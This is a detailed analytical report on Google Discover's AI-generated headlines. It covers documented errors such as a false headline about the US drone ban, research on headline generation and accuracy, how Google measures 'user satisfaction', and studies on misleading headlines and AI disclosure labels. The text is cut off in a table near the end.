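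Google has not disclosed whether anyone checks Discover's AI-written headlines. Checking them would take a lot of work because the feed covers so many subjects. But if everyone who sees a trending topic card gets the same headline, one person could check it for all of them.

### Google's research on the problem in 2020

Gu, Mao and colleagues at Google and the University of Illinois described a detailed version of this method in *Generating Representative Headlines for News Stories* (2020), more than five years before The Verge's first report. They wanted short headlines for groups of articles, such as "Raptors vs. Bucks" for coverage of a basketball series. They argued that publishers' titles are often too long for phones and that each title suits only its own article.

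There is no public evidence that Discover uses Gu and colleagues' system. Google News already put headlines above groups of articles at the time, and the researchers thought their results could support "large-scale production models", but neither fact establishes a link to Discover. The length of the headlines doesn't establish one either. The researchers set a limit of 35 characters, and all nine headlines that Hollister quoted in December would fit, but so would most four-word headlines. A January headline, "Dispatch sold millions; few avoided romance", has 43 characters.

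The system is still a useful example of how such headlines can be made. The researchers trained it on headlines that crowdworkers wrote for about 367,000 groups of articles published between May 2018 and May 2019, and had other people check the headlines. A group could contain hundreds of articles, so the writers saw only the three to five most typical ones.

Even people lose information in headlines this short. For a group of five articles about the Alabama Senate passing a near-total abortion ban, the human-written headline was "alabama senate abortion bill", which omits both what the bill would do and that it passed.

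Writing headlines by hand was slow and expensive, so the researchers also found a way to produce training examples automatically. They scored each title in a group by how well it described the other articles, using a model that had learned to tell real pairs of titles and articles from random ones. The title with the highest average score became the group's headline if that score was high enough. The Alabama group's headline was "Alabama Senate approves near-total abortion ban". Only about a fifth of the groups had a title that scored high enough, but they provided about 2.2 million more examples.

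The model learned from publishers' titles but did not receive them when it wrote a new headline. Gu and colleagues gave it only the articles' main text, partly because titles increase the risk of "clickbaity and biased headlines". They limited the text to 200 tokens per article, which is usually no more than the first few paragraphs.

The part of the system most relevant to Discover's mistakes deals with articles that don't belong in the group. The model works out a likely next word from each article and then combines the results, giving some articles more weight than others. Each article's weight depends on "votes" from the rest of the group:

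$$w_a = \frac{\exp(v_a)}{\sum_b \exp(v_b)}, \qquad v_a = \sum_{b \neq a} Q_b \cdot K_a$$

Here *w* is the weight of article *a*, and *v* is the total vote it gets from the other articles. The model learns to compute two lists of numbers, Q and K, from each article so that articles on the same subject give each other high votes. Suppose two articles about a basketball game each get a total vote of 4, and an unrelated article gets 0. Their weights are then about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so the unrelated article has almost no influence on the headline.

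Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing one article in every group with a random one. One group then contained two articles about the baseball player Austin Riley's first major-league game and one about the seventh game of a basketball final in the Philippines. With a weighting method that didn't use voting between articles, the model produced "austin riley homers in game 7", which combined Riley's home run with the basketball game. With voting, it produced "austin riley mlb debut", the same headline a human had written.

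The researchers measured success with ROUGE, a family of scores for how much the wording of a generated headline overlaps with a human one. On ROUGE-L, which rewards matching words in the same order and runs from 0 to 1, the full system scored 0.703. The same model trained only on the human headlines scored 0.542. Choosing the most representative existing title scored 0.413, though those titles were about twice as long as the human headlines, which lowered the score. When the researchers put a stray article in every group, the full system's score fell only to 0.689.

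These scores do not measure whether a headline is true. If the human headline were "US keeps foreign drone ban", the false headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" would share four of its five words, in the same order, and score 0.8, which is higher than the full system's average. A developer who relied on such scores could improve a system for years without discovering how often its headlines were wrong.

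### Error rates in related products

More recent studies have measured the accuracy of AI answers about the news and in Google Search, the nearest available comparisons to Discover's headlines. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), researchers asked each of six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots got 1,497 of the 12,600 answers wrong, or about 12%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. When the researchers let the chatbots answer freely instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

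In 32.7% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had relied on a source that covered the same theme but gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site. In another 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had not found relevant enough material.

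When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always answered correctly. This is encouraging for a headline system whose articles belong together, because it doesn't have to search for sources. It also suggests that grouping the wrong articles could cause serious errors in headlines even if the language model is good.

AI Overviews are a closer comparison for Discover's headlines, since Google makes both. The AI company Oumi tested 4,326 of them for The New York Times. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), 85% were accurate with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. The Times also classed more than half of the accurate answers as "ungrounded", meaning the linked pages did not fully support them. Similarly, an AI headline can be true but link to an article about something else.

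Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". The questions came from SimpleQA, a test made by OpenAI. The Decoder explains that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the error rate is probably higher than for ordinary searches. Google also objected that the test contains incorrect information.

Neither 12% nor 9% is a good estimate for Discover. A headline contains fewer claims than an AI Overview, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, but it has less space for the details that prevent misunderstandings. The tests also date from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better.

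### What went wrong in the recorded headlines

Hollister and 9to5Google's Ben Schoon described 23 AI headlines between them in December 2025 and January 2026. The table compares ten of these with the publishers' headlines or with what the articles reported.

| AI headline | Publisher's headline or article | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft developers using AI" | "How Microsoft’s developers are using AI" | Lost the point |
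| "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | One German shop sold more AMD cards in a single week | Lost the scale |
| "BG3 players exploit children" | Players of a video game can create "an army of unkillable kids" | Lost the fictional setting |
| "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | A faster type of charger usually makes little difference | Turned a small benefit into harm |
| "Steam Machine price revealed" | The maker had not revealed the price | Unsupported claim |
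| "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" | Amazon shipped a graphics card after the buyer had cancelled | Unsupported claim |
| "US reverses foreign drone ban" | The ban remained in force | Reversal |
| "Robots & AI Take CES" | The article's conclusion was roughly the opposite | Reversal |
| "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" | A different company's 3D screen | Mixed-up stories |
| "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives" | A 2024 device was apparently back in stock | Old news |

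The headline about *Baldur's Gate 3*, a fantasy game, shows how badly a headline can mislead when it loses context. PC Gamer's headline, which Android Authority reproduced, began with a joke about child labour but made clear that the children were characters in a game. The AI headline kept the references to exploitation and children but shortened the game's name to "BG3", so it looks like a report of child abuse to anyone who doesn't know the abbreviation.

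When the AI shortened the Qi2 headline, it also changed the claim. Qi2 is a standard for wireless charging, and Pixels are Google's own phones. The article's headline, quoted by 9to5Google, began "Don’t buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" and went on to recommend the "slower" charger. The AI may have applied the word "slower" to the phones.

Google's early limit of about four words must have made such mistakes more likely. It probably explains "AI tag debate heats", which needs an "up" to be normal English. But the limit doesn't excuse the false headlines, because accurate ones, such as "Steam Machine price unknown", could have been just as short. The problems also continued after Google relaxed the limit. In January, Schoon found an AI headline on a 9to5Google story about the navigation app Waze, which was advertising "new" features it had announced almost two years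 earlier. The headline left out the features' age, which was the point of the story.

The Steam Machine headline may be an example of the weakness Google described to websites, in which a likely sequence of words replaces a fact. Articles about new games hardware often announce a price, and Ars Technica warned readers in its headline not to "expect it to be priced like" a console. The error could also have come from another article in the group that reported a rumour as fact. Whatever the cause, Google did not fix the problem quickly. The Steam Machine headline of 26 December, "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge", was also wrong.

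Mixed-up stories are different, because the headline may be true of some article other than the one the card links to. Hollister suspected that the headline about 3D screens belonged to a CNET story, not the TechRadar story Google linked to. Another card's headline was about a graphics card maker's comments on a memory shortage, but the card linked to a Digitimes article about a memory maker. Austin Riley's "game 7" came about in much the same way. If bad grouping is the cause, a better language model wouldn't help unless it could also detect that an article didn't belong.

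Old news is harder to catch with an automatic check. The ROG Ally X is a handheld games console that came out in 2024, and Hollister believed the January article was about Best Buy, a shop, restocking it. Such an article can support a headline saying the console has arrived, if "arrived" means that people can now buy it. To detect that the headline is misleading, the software would have to compare it with earlier coverage as well as with the articles in the group, because the January article might not mention that the console had already been on sale.

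Some headlines were not wrong but told readers nothing useful. It's hard to guess what "Schedule 1 farming backup" or "Fares: Need AAA & AA Games" is about without opening the article. "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut" is clear, but it left out the reason to care about the monitors. The story, by Jay Peters of The Verge, was about a kind of screen that can display sharper text and more accurate colours.

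### The drone ban that wasn't reversed

"US reverses foreign drone ban" is the easiest mistake to investigate, because public documents cover the events behind it. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio in the United States, added foreign-made drones and their most important components to its Covered List. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for import or sale. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban did not affect models already approved, and people could keep flying drones they owned.

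The FCC published that fact sheet on 7 January 2026, when it narrowed the ban. It exempted drones and components until 1 January 2027 if they were on a list kept by the Department of War or counted as domestic products under the government's Buy American rules. Other new foreign models remained banned, including those from the Chinese company DJI, one of the world's biggest drone makers.

Later that week, the Commerce Department withdrew a separate proposal to restrict Chinese drones, according to DroneDJ (2026). This did not lift any restriction. McNabb (2026), in *Headlines on Chinese Drones May Mislead*, explains that the department had not yet published the proposal as a proposed rule.

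Reports differ on why the Commerce Department dropped its proposal. According to PCMag, the FCC's ban had made it redundant. Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Commerce lifts planned crackdown on Chinese drones, including DJI*, following Reuters, linked the decision to better relations with China before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. Either way, the decision did not affect the FCC's ban. The FCC had already stated in its fact sheet that the Covered List was independent of the Commerce Department's rules.

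Google's headline appeared the following week. If it referred to the Commerce Department, it was false, because the department had no ban to reverse. If it referred to the FCC, it misrepresented a temporary, partial exemption as the end of the ban. Either way, it contradicted the PCMag article it linked to, in which Jim Fisher asked whether the government had dropped the ban and answered "No".

The AI may have copied the mistake from human headlines. Fisher and McNabb both complained about misleading ones. Even specialist publications described the January exemption in broad terms, as in AVweb's *FCC Rolls Back Foreign Drone Ban*. The closest match is Daleo's article in the aviation magazine Flying, *FCC Partially Reverses Foreign Drone Ban*, whose headline continues "But Not For DJI". Removing "Partially" and the ending and changing "FCC" to "US" gives Google's headline. This may be a coincidence,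 since the remaining words are obvious ones for the subject and there is no evidence that Google had put Flying's article in the group.

The AI could also have merged the two events, taking the withdrawal from one and the existing ban from the other. Or it could have misused PCMag's text, which contained the false claim as a question before denying it. Hollister noted that the same headline appeared on other outlets' stories too, so Google had more than one article to draw on. Without the list of articles, we can't tell which explanation is right.

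McNabb considered the reports about the Commerce Department accurate and blamed the headlines for the confusion. The 2020 system never received headlines, so it would have been less likely to repeat them.

The voting method might have made things worse, however. It favours information that most of the articles share. If several articles reported a withdrawal or an exemption and only PCMag's explained how little had changed, PCMag's article would have looked like the outlier. The method can't distinguish an article that doesn't belong in the group from one that corrects the others. A final check would have the same weakness if it tested only whether most of the articles supported the headline. To protect PCMag, it would have to compare the headline with the article the picture came from.

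### The headlines that were acceptable

Hollister accepted the headlines "Origami model wins prize" and "Hyundai, Kia gain share". Schoon was fairly satisfied with the AI headline on a PCMag article about a fault that made lights appear offline in Google Home, calling it concise but "somewhat messy". The headlines about the OLED monitors and Lego's March launch were also understandable, though Hollister objected to what they left out.

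Most of these stories reported simple events, such as somebody winning a prize, two companies selling more cars, or a product coming out. Several of the worst mistakes were on articles about something that had not happened. The price was still secret, the charger did not charge phones much faster, and the government had not lifted the ban. Such articles use most of the same words as articles reporting that the event did happen, plus a "not" or its equivalent, which is easy to lose in a short headline. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of cases that journalists chose because they were striking.

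### Why nobody knows the error rate

That choice also means the examples can't show how often AI headlines are wrong. Hollister described only two of the nine December headlines as fine, but that doesn't mean 78% of Discover's AI headlines were bad. The article was about bad headlines, so accurate ones were less likely to be included.

The selection may also leave out mistakes. Hollister and Schoon cover technology and could spot errors in stories that they or their colleagues had written, but they would have been less likely to notice a subtle error about a court case or a medical trial. The true error rate could be much lower than the examples suggest, or errors could be more common in subjects that technology journalists don't follow.

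Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of Discover's AI headlines. An audit would need to record every AI headline, good or bad, that appeared in a set of feeds over several weeks. Because Google personalises Discover, the researchers would need many accounts with different interests, ideally in each country that has the feature. They would also have to immediately save the linked article and the full list of other articles in its group, since outlets update their stories and Google can change the group.

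At least two people should then judge each headline separately, using definitions agreed in advance. They would have to ask whether the linked article supports the headline, whether the other articles in the group do, and whether the headline would mislead an ordinary reader. The answers can differ. For example, the other articles might support "Glasses-free 3D tech wows" even if the linked one doesn't, while "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" is arguably true but still misleading.

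The judges should assess the publishers' headlines in the same way, preferably without knowing which ones AI wrote, so that the audit can compare the error rates of AI and human headlines. This comparison matters because, in the drone case, human headlines had already confused people before Google's appeared.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If 9% of the headlines were wrong, as in the test of AI Overviews with Gemini 3, a random sample of 400 would put the rate between about 6% and 12%, and a sample of 1,000 between about 7% and 11%. In practice the researchers would need more headlines than that, because many cards cover the same few big stories and one mistake can appear in feeds all over the country.

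Even then, they would know only the share of headlines that were wrong, not the share of views that went to wrong headlines. A mistake about a minor gadget might reach a few hundred people, while one about an election might reach several million. Google could calculate the share of views from its own records, but outside researchers can't see how many people each card reached.

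## How does Google decide that a test has succeeded?

Google's only public reason for keeping AI headlines was Kutz's statement in January 2026 that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". Google did not define satisfaction or publish any figures or comparison to support the claim.

The most important missing detail is what Google compared the feature with, because a feature can only perform well relative to something else. Google may have compared trending topic cards with ordinary cards, with older cards that had an AI summary but no AI headline, or with a feed that had no such cards. Since Kutz was judging the whole card, Google would have to show one group a card with an AI headline and another group the same card with a publisher's headline to measure the headline's effect.

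### What "user satisfaction" can mean

A company can ask people whether they are satisfied or infer it from what they do. The table lists five common measures and shows how a false headline could affect each.

| Measure | Good result | Possible effect of a false headline |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in the feed | People call the card useful | They answer before learning that the headline is wrong |
| Clicks | More people open the card | "Steam Machine price revealed" attracts people who want to know the price |
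| Time spent | People stay longer | They search the article for a price it doesn't contain |
| Return visits | People come back to Discover | One bad headline is unlikely to break a habit |
| Hidden or dismissed cards | Fewer people reject the card | Only those who notice the mistake have a reason to reject it |

Google came closest to publicly defining success in Discover almost a year after Kutz's statement, when it discussed a different change. At an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, it presented its efforts against "AI slop", poor material that spammers mass-produce with generative AI. Discover had started using signals from Search to detect this material. According to a slide reproduced in Schwartz (2026), *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*, "user feedback reports and negative card interactions decreased substantially" afterwards. Google evidently counts complaints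 and rejected cards, though it again gave no numbers.

Clicks matter in Discover too, at least for choosing articles. The trade publication Search Engine Land describes a model on Google's servers that predicts how likely someone is to click on an article. The app sends Google the page's title and its record of past clicks, among other things. Google therefore had the data to judge AI headlines by clicks, but this doesn't establish that it did.

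Researchers have found that clicks and satisfaction can diverge. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube system that predicts engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, as separate goals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Milli and colleagues, compares Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one and reports that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. If Kutz meant that people said they liked the cards, that is better evidence than a rise in clicks, though people can also like a false headline.

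### How Google tests a change

Google has published much more about testing in Search than in Discover. *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes a process of human ratings, live experiments and a final review. It doesn't mention Discover, but the executive who announced the "Dive deeper" test in Discover runs product development for Search, so Search and Discover probably share much of this process.

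The ratings come from search quality raters, outside workers who follow published guidelines. Google had more than 10,000 of them in 2020, according to *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020), written by its public liaison for Search. Google takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters the results with and without the proposed change. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider whether a recipe's instructions are easy to follow and look up whether its author has cooking credentials. The ratings help Google judge the change but do not directly affect any page's ranking.

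This method would need some adjustment for Discover, which has no query to judge the results against. Raters have a big advantage over ordinary users because Google pays them to open the pages. A rater who read PCMag's article would have seen at once that the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" was wrong. Google has not disclosed whether raters ever saw Discover's AI headlines.

In a live experiment, Google turns on the change for a small share of people, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group. It looks at what they click on, how long they take to click and whether they abandon a search. Sullivan also mentions more basic checks, such as whether people tapped the new feature or scrolled past it, and whether it slowed the page down.

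Even 0.1% of Discover's 2018 audience would be 800,000 people. With a control group of the same size, Google could just about distinguish a card that 10.1% of people tap from one that 10.0% tap. A small sample is therefore unlikely to be the weakness in Google's claim about satisfaction, and what Google measured is a more serious question.

Finally, experienced engineers and data scientists, along with legal and privacy experts, review the results and decide whether to launch the change. Google promises not to launch a change unless it can show that the change "actually makes things better for people".

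### How many tests lead to a launch

Google's latest published counts are for 2023. The table compares them with Sullivan's figures for 2019. Both sets cover Search.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | More than 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | About 3,600 | 4,781 |

The work with raters roughly doubled in four years, while the number of live experiments hardly changed. That number is somewhat lower than the "tens of thousands" a year that Columbia Journalism Review mentions. Google can run so many at once partly because it separates them by subject. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems*, based on a list of about 1,200 experiments, explains that subjects such as shopping, travel and sport each have their own experimental space, so teams can test in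 parallel without interfering with one another.

In 2023 there were 28 launches for every 100 live experiments, up from about 21 in 2019. A change in a live experiment would have a 28% chance of launching only if Google tested each change exactly once. If Google ran three live experiments on each change, perhaps with different designs or larger groups, the 16,871 experiments in 2023 would cover about 5,624 changes, and the 4,781 launches would be 85% of them. The 85% figure also assumes that every launch had a live experiment in the same year.

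The odds look far worse in Google's own summary, which lists more than 700,000 experiments that led to more than 4,000 improvements. That is less than 1%, but the experiments include quality tests with raters. Sullivan took the gap between live experiments and launches in 2019 as a sign that "only the best and most useful improvements" get through. It could equally mean that Google tests the same improvement several times.

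So we can't use the counts to estimate how likely the AI headlines of December 2025 were to survive, because the counts cover a different product and combine tiny adjustments with major new features. But they make it implausible that Google launches everything it tries, unless it runs three or four live experiments for nearly every change.

### How satisfaction can rise while accuracy falls

Imagine that Google shows 1,000 people a card with a publisher's headline and another 1,000 a card with an AI headline, then asks everyone whether the card was useful. The cards cover many different stories. The publishers' headlines are false 5% of the time and the AI headlines 20% of the time. In both groups, one person in ten opens the article. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

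People who don't open the article can judge only the card. Suppose 60% of them are satisfied with the publisher's headline and 70% with the AI headline, because it is shorter. Those who open the article can check the headline, so 80% of them are satisfied if it was true but only 20% if it was false. The share of satisfied people is then

$$S = (1-p)\,q + p\,\big[0.8\,(1-e) + 0.2\,e\big]$$

where *p* is the share who open the article, *q* is the share of the others who are satisfied, and *e* is the share of headlines that are false.

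| | Publishers' headlines | AI headlines |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw a false headline | 50 | 200 |
| Satisfied, did not open the article | 540 of 900 | 630 of 900 |
| Satisfied, opened the article | 77 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Satisfied in total | 61.7% | 69.8% |

Satisfaction rises by about eight percentage points even though four times as many people see a false headline. The extra mistakes lower satisfaction by less than one point because they annoy only the few people who open the article. Of the 200 people who see a false AI headline, 180 never open the article, so they have no chance to learn from it that the headline is false. With these numbers, the publishers' headlines would score higher in the survey only if more than about 53% of all readers opened the article.

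The real figures could be very different. Some people will spot a false headline without opening the article, because they know the subject or have seen the news elsewhere. People who keep finding mistakes may lose trust in the whole feed, and a long experiment could detect this, especially if Google tracked complaints. But a satisfaction score will usually understate errors that most people don't notice, and the headline is the part of an article that people are most likely to read on its own.

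Google could avoid the problem by measuring accuracy separately and refusing to launch a card that made it worse. Measuring accuracy is feasible, since outsiders have done it for AI Overviews. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from the sources. Google also runs its own checks. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a document on attribution and factuality, published by Google in November 2026, that covers how Google checks generated responses before showing them and evaluates them afterwards. The document is mainly about Search, but it mentions Discover as a place where Google uses web content to find fresh, relevant information for each user. Google may therefore have accuracy figures for Discover's AI headlines, but Kutz mentioned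 only satisfaction.

### What Google asks of publishers

Google does not let publishers justify a misleading headline by pointing to satisfied readers. Its *Discover content policies* prohibit previews that mislead people into opening an article by "promising details which aren't reflected in the underlying content". Google may remove the article from Discover and, after repeated or especially bad violations, exclude the whole site. The AI-written headline "Steam Machine price revealed" would violate this policy if Ars Technica had written it.

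Google enforces the rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issues Manual Actions Over Google Discover Policy Violations* quotes someone who had received notices for seven publishers on the same day. Google's examples were all pages with catchy headlines, which that person called a common way to get more clicks from Discover.

Under the same policies, news sites should provide clear bylines and information about the publisher, because visitors want to "understand who writes and publishes the content they read". It is harder for readers to tell who wrote a headline when an AI version appears beside an outlet's name and the disclosure label is hidden until they tap.

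On 5 February 2026, 13 days after The Verge published Kutz's statement, Google (2026) updated the systems that choose articles for Discover. The update was meant to show people more local material and more in-depth, original work from sites with expertise in a subject, and to reduce "sensational content and clickbait". Google began with English-language users in the United States and planned to extend the update to all countries and languages. It wrote that, in its testing, people considered Discover "more useful and worthwhile" with the update. This is slightly more informative than "performs well" because it compares Discover with and without the change, but Google again gave no figures.

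The update concerned which articles appear in the feed. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it also covered the headlines Google's AI writes for them.

Google changed its advice to publishers on the same day, citing the update as the reason in its *Latest documentation updates*. The new advice is more specific about what counts as clickbait. According to Momentic's *Google updates its Get on Discover recommendations*, it warns against "misleading or exaggerated details" in titles, snippets and images, and against withholding information that people need to understand what an article is about. Several AI headlines would fail the second standard, including "Schedule 1 farming backup", which leaves out nearly everything a reader would need.

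Google's advice on AI-generated text is stricter still. By December 2025, Google was already asking websites to focus on accuracy when they generated content automatically, including page titles. In October 2026, it told sites to check such text by hand and called this step "critical", according to Rijo (2026) in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*. The advice covered titles, page descriptions, structured data and the text that describes images. Google said it was bringing its guidance page into line with its presentations at developer events, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*, so it had apparently been giving website owners similar advice in person for some time.

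Google could reply that its warning applies to models that write from memory, while Discover's software works from articles. Rijo makes a similar distinction for AI Overviews, but adds that giving a model documents reduces errors and does not eliminate them. In a Stanford study of legal research tools that look up documents before answering, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained hallucinations.

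Google's rules for publishers are also partly a defence against spam, and Google has no need to trick its own systems into recommending a card. That is a fair reason to penalise Google and publishers differently, but not to hold Google to a lower standard of accuracy, because a false headline misleads readers whoever wrote it.

### The case for a short overview

The best argument for Google's approach is that people can't open everything in their feed. If a dozen outlets cover the same event, a short description of it may be more useful than any one outlet's headline, particularly if that headline is a joke or withholds the main fact to attract clicks. Someone who reads "Hyundai, Kia gain share" and moves on has learned something true and saved time. Google would be right to count that person as satisfied, even though the publisher got no visit.

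This is a good argument for short, accurate headlines, but it can't justify false ones, which mislead people about what they are choosing. Google could test the argument by showing two groups the same stories, one group with AI headlines and the other with publishers' headlines, and asking each person to pick a few. After they had read the articles, it could ask whether each was what they had expected. It should also ask what they believed about the stories they skipped, and check whether it was true.

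## What do misleading headlines in a feed do to readers and publishers?

Some people who see a false AI headline open the article, where they can usually find the correct information, while others scroll past. Researchers have studied both situations with ordinary news headlines, and their findings apply only partly to Discover.

### People who open the article

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested headlines that were misleading but not plainly false in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 Australian students read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a slight recent rise and a bigger long-term fall. Some students saw a headline that gave the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate",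 while others saw one like "Number of Burglaries Going Up". The articles were otherwise the same, but students who saw the misleading headlines scored 46% on a memory test, compared with 58% for the rest.

The students could still reason correctly about these stories. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), the mismatch was obvious enough for readers to notice it and correct their impressions. With opinion pieces, by contrast, misleading headlines did not affect memory but did affect the conclusions people drew.

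In a second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photo of one of the people involved, who was not always the person in the headline. When the headline was about the culprit, students rated photos of victims and prosecutors more negatively. A trending topic card can create the same mismatch between photo and headline, because Google takes the picture from one outlet and may base the headline on several. The known mistakes of this kind involve screens and power banks, but a similar mistake on a crime story could damage an innocent person's reputation.

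Carcioppolo and colleagues ran larger experiments in the United States for *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. The second had 1,674 participants and used articles on air pollution, personality and HIV. Each participant saw a headline that was accurate, exaggerated or phrased as a question, either alone or with the full article. For example, the exaggerated version of "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice" was "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals".

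Participants then answered three true-or-false questions about what the article reported (recognition) and three that required them to apply it (comprehension). For each set of three, the table shows how many fewer questions those who saw a misleading headline got right than those who saw the accurate one. The researchers report the figures for the full article, and those for the headline alone are calculated from their averages.

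| | Headline alone | Headline and full article |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, exaggerated headline | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Recognition, question headline | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Comprehension, exaggerated headline | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Comprehension, question headline | 0.59 | 0.13 (may be chance) |

Reading the article closed more than half the gap in every case, but usually not all of it. Part of the gap after reading only the headline comes from the test itself, because an accurate headline gives away some of the answers. In the first experiment, with 629 people and one article about white wine and skin cancer, people who read the full article with a clickbait headline again had lower recognition scores but about the same comprehension.

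The more recent *Framing the News* (Smoak, Barideaux and Christ, 2026) found no consistent effect, though it tested tone rather than facts. Participants read an article about censorship under a headline whose tone matched or clashed with it. Among 143 students, a positive headline went with better comprehension when the article was negative, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effect disappeared in a second sample of 191 people. Only 37 of the students rated the headline's tone as the researchers intended, even though everyone had to type the headline out first, so the difference in tone was probably too weak to reveal much.

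These experiments probably overstate the lasting harm to people who open an article from Discover. The participants saw only the misleading headline, while readers who tap the picture in Discover also see the outlet's own, usually accurate headline above the text. Someone who taps on "US reverses foreign drone ban" should notice that the article contradicts it.

Subtler errors may mislead readers for longer. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" resembles the burglary headline because it makes a real but minor fact (one shop's sales in one week) sound like the main trend. A reader who skims the article could easily leave with the wrong impression, and nothing in the article would directly contradict the headline.

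PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in which sensational wording made people less likely to believe a headline at first, but their belief rebounded two weeks later, even if they had read a full article explaining the subject. Many of Google's AI headlines are too flat to count as sensational, so this finding may not apply to them. But a survey taken right after people see a card could not detect a delayed effect.

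### People who scroll past

Someone who doesn't open the article sees only the card, so the first column of the table is the better guide to how much they misunderstand. These people also matter because a headline can spread further than the article. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the links people forwarded were ones they had not clicked on first. Sharing without clicking was more common with political content, especially if it was extreme or matched the user's own views.

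The study counted shared links, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of people who see a headline never open the article. It also covers Facebook, which people use largely for sharing, whereas Discover is mainly for reading. When someone posts a Discover article in another app, that app usually builds the preview from the outlet's page, including the og:title tag, so their friends would probably see the publisher's headline instead of the AI one. The Facebook study is therefore good evidence that people pass on news they haven't read, but weak evidence that Google's headlines spread beyond Discover. Someone who saw the Discover card may still repeat its false claim in conversation.

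### Whether an AI label would help

Google's disclosure label appears only after a tap. Most research on AI labels concerns labels in plain view, so it is more useful for predicting what would happen if Google made its label visible without a tap than for understanding the effects of the card as it was in January 2026.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, almost 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of the headlines from the full articles, much as Google's AI might. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated their own willingness to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, while the label "False" lowered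 them by 9.33.

Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the human ones, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. This is a bad sign for Discover, because readers who don't distrust AI headlines on sight have little reason to be careful when the label is hidden.

However, a visible label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so it would cast doubt on "Origami model wins prize" along with the drone headline. In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical because they assumed AI had done everything, including choosing the topic. When they learned that AI had only improved the wording or written a first draft, the label no longer made them more sceptical. Google's label is vague about what AI wrote, so readers may make their own assumptions.

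Altay and Gilardi left out the outlets' names, which are prominent on Discover cards. A trusted name could make people ignore the label, but another British study suggests that the label would still have some effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a note saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for it or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

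The study took place in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label had a smaller effect on participants who had first read a short explanation of the technology. Labels may therefore matter less as more people become familiar with AI.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line label with a paragraph explaining what AI had done and how to report errors. The paragraph lowered people's trust and made them less willing to subscribe to a fictional news outlet. The label did neither, but with only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the two larger studies.

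Prajod and colleagues let participants spend a token to see the source behind an article, and participants did so more often when there was a label, even a short one. If a label in plain view had the same effect on a trending topic card in Discover, more people would open the list of articles and see the publishers' own headlines. Google's warning that AI can make mistakes might encourage them further. None of the labels in these experiments included that warning, though the long one invited readers to report errors.

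### Why Discover matters to publishers

Publishers have come to depend on Discover as Google Search has sent them fewer readers. The most widely quoted evidence is an analysis of more than 400 news publishers worldwide by NewzDash, a company that tracks news outlets' traffic from Google. Its chief executive, John Shehata, published the analysis on LinkedIn on 23 December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (2025) reproduces the main results, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the figures for the years in between.

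| | 2023 | 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
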